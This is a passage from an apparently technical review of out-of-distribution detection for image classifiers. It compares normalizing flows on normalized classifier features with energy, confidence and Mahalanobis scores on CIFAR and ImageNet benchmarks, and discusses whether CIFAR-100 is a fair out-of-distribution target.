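The smaller number of dimensions is unlikely to explain this large improvement, since 1,792 is more than half of 3,072. The one mediocre result is on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, two datasets that look very different to people. Using features therefore changes which datasets are close, rather than uniformly moving all out-of-distribution data further away. The experiment did not include CIFAR-100.

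In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) trained a ResNet18 classifier on labelled CIFAR-10 images. They took the 512 numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer, scaled each vector to length 1 and trained a Glow flow on these vectors for one epoch. They compared the flow's likelihood with two scores from the same classifier: its highest class probability and the energy score, which combines its outputs for all classes.

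| CIFAR-10 against | Flow on features | Energy score | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.994 | 0.873 | 0.909 |
| SVHN | 0.961 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.888 |
| CelebA | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.884 | 0.859 |

An AUROC of 0.859 on single CIFAR-100 images is far better than pixel flows achieve with whole batches. But most of this performance comes from the classifier, because its highest class probability does equally well without a flow, and the energy score does better. The flow helps on noise and SVHN, which are further from the training distribution.

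The same division appears on ImageNet. With features from a ResNet50, the flow had an AUROC of 0.982 on Textures, a collection of surface patterns, compared with 0.904 for ReAct, the best of the classifier-based scores. On Places, a set of scenes filtered to exclude ImageNet's classes, the flow had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.919 for ReAct. With features from a Swin-T transformer, the flow's AUROC on Places rose to 0.770, still below the 0.803 obtained by using the highest class probability as the score.

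Scaling the features matters most for the near pair. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.577 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.965 to 0.856 on SVHN. Cook and colleagues explain that the length of a feature vector mainly reflects the classifier's confidence. A perfect picture of a cat can have an unusually long vector, so a flow trained on unscaled features may give it a low density. With the Swin-T features, however, scaling lowered the result on Places from 0.796 to 0.770.

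Longer training made detection worse here too. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC fell from 0.961 at the start of training to 0.844 after 999 more epochs, as the flow fitted the CIFAR-10 features more closely and assigned higher likelihoods to the SVHN features. The best choice of flow also depends on how close the out-of-distribution data is to the training data. On SVHN, which is far from CIFAR-10, residual flows and Glow both reached about 0.97, while RealNVP reached 0.921. On CIFAR-100, which is closer, RealNVP was best at 0.863 and the residual flow was worst at 0.803.

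Cook and colleagues also compared 80 ImageNet classifiers and found that the flow worked best on those that pack each class into a tight cluster, with a correlation of 0.72 between tightness and AUROC. They measured this only on Textures, so the result doesn't show which network to choose for detecting inputs close to the training distribution.

Results for other feature-based scores suggest that using features can nearly close the gap in detection performance between near and far data. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) used ResNet18 features, with CIFAR-100 as the training set. Mahalanobis scores measure how far an input's features lie from the class averages, relative to the normal variation in each direction. One such score averaged an AUROC of 0.802 on two near datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and 0.830 on four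 far ones. A mixture of Gaussians averaged 0.803 on the near datasets and 0.789 on the far ones. The near results are respectable, but the far results are poor compared with those usually reported on SVHN.

How well such scores work depends on where the features come from. According to *GradPCA* (2025), Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are strong on CIFAR-100 when the network was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. When the network was trained only on CIFAR-100, other methods did better, including scores based on the classifier's confidence. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that scaling features to a common length consistently improved the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet across test sets, including two designed to be hard, SSB-hard and NINCO. This agrees with what Cook and colleagues found for flows. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses a similar design, with a flow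 on scaled ResNet18 features.

Pretrained features have two drawbacks. A network trained on ImageNet has probably been trained on images of buses, wolves and many other things that appear in CIFAR-100, so the test is easier than it looks, because this content is new only to the flow. Features learned for recognising objects may also fail to capture the change that matters in other settings, such as a faint artefact from a new scanner.

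None of these studies applied a KS test to batches of features. GOD2KS works on raw pixels and could be applied to features without modification. If detecting single CIFAR-100 images from their features gives an AUROC of 0.86, a batch of ten might be enough for near-perfect detection, provided that random projections preserve the difference.

### Is CIFAR-100 a fair target?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have separate lists of classes, but many are closely related, such as dogs and wolves or trucks and buses. One defence of the pixel-based tests is that the two datasets are so similar. Nalisnick and colleagues say their weak result is not surprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, which is not literally true. The subset relation would also have to be reversed to explain the result, because their test can fail for any batch size when the typical set of the out-of-distribution data, here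 CIFAR-100, lies inside the model's.

Overlapping content limits how well any detector can perform. If a share s of the foreign images were indistinguishable from the training data, a detector could only guess on those, and its AUROC for single images could not exceed 1 − s/2. The energy score reaches 0.884, so at most about 23% of CIFAR-100 is indistinguishable from CIFAR-10. Most generative models reach only 0.50 to 0.62, so the pixel-based methods fail mainly because they miss differences that exist, and only to a small extent because the datasets overlap.

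Whether failing to detect CIFAR-100 matters depends on what the detector protects. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 will give a CIFAR-100 image of a wolf one of its ten labels, so CIFAR-100 is a fair and important target for that system. A monitor for camera failures need not raise an alarm when wolves replace dogs, so a test that ignores this change suits it better.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from their own failure that the field needs a way to quantify how much a dataset differs from the training data. One practical measure would be the AUROC of a classifier trained on examples from both datasets to tell them apart. If the classifier reached 0.95 on a pair where a detector reached 0.60, the detector would be at fault. If the classifier also reached only 0.60, the pair would be a poor test of detectors that score single images, though a large enough batch could still reveal the difference.
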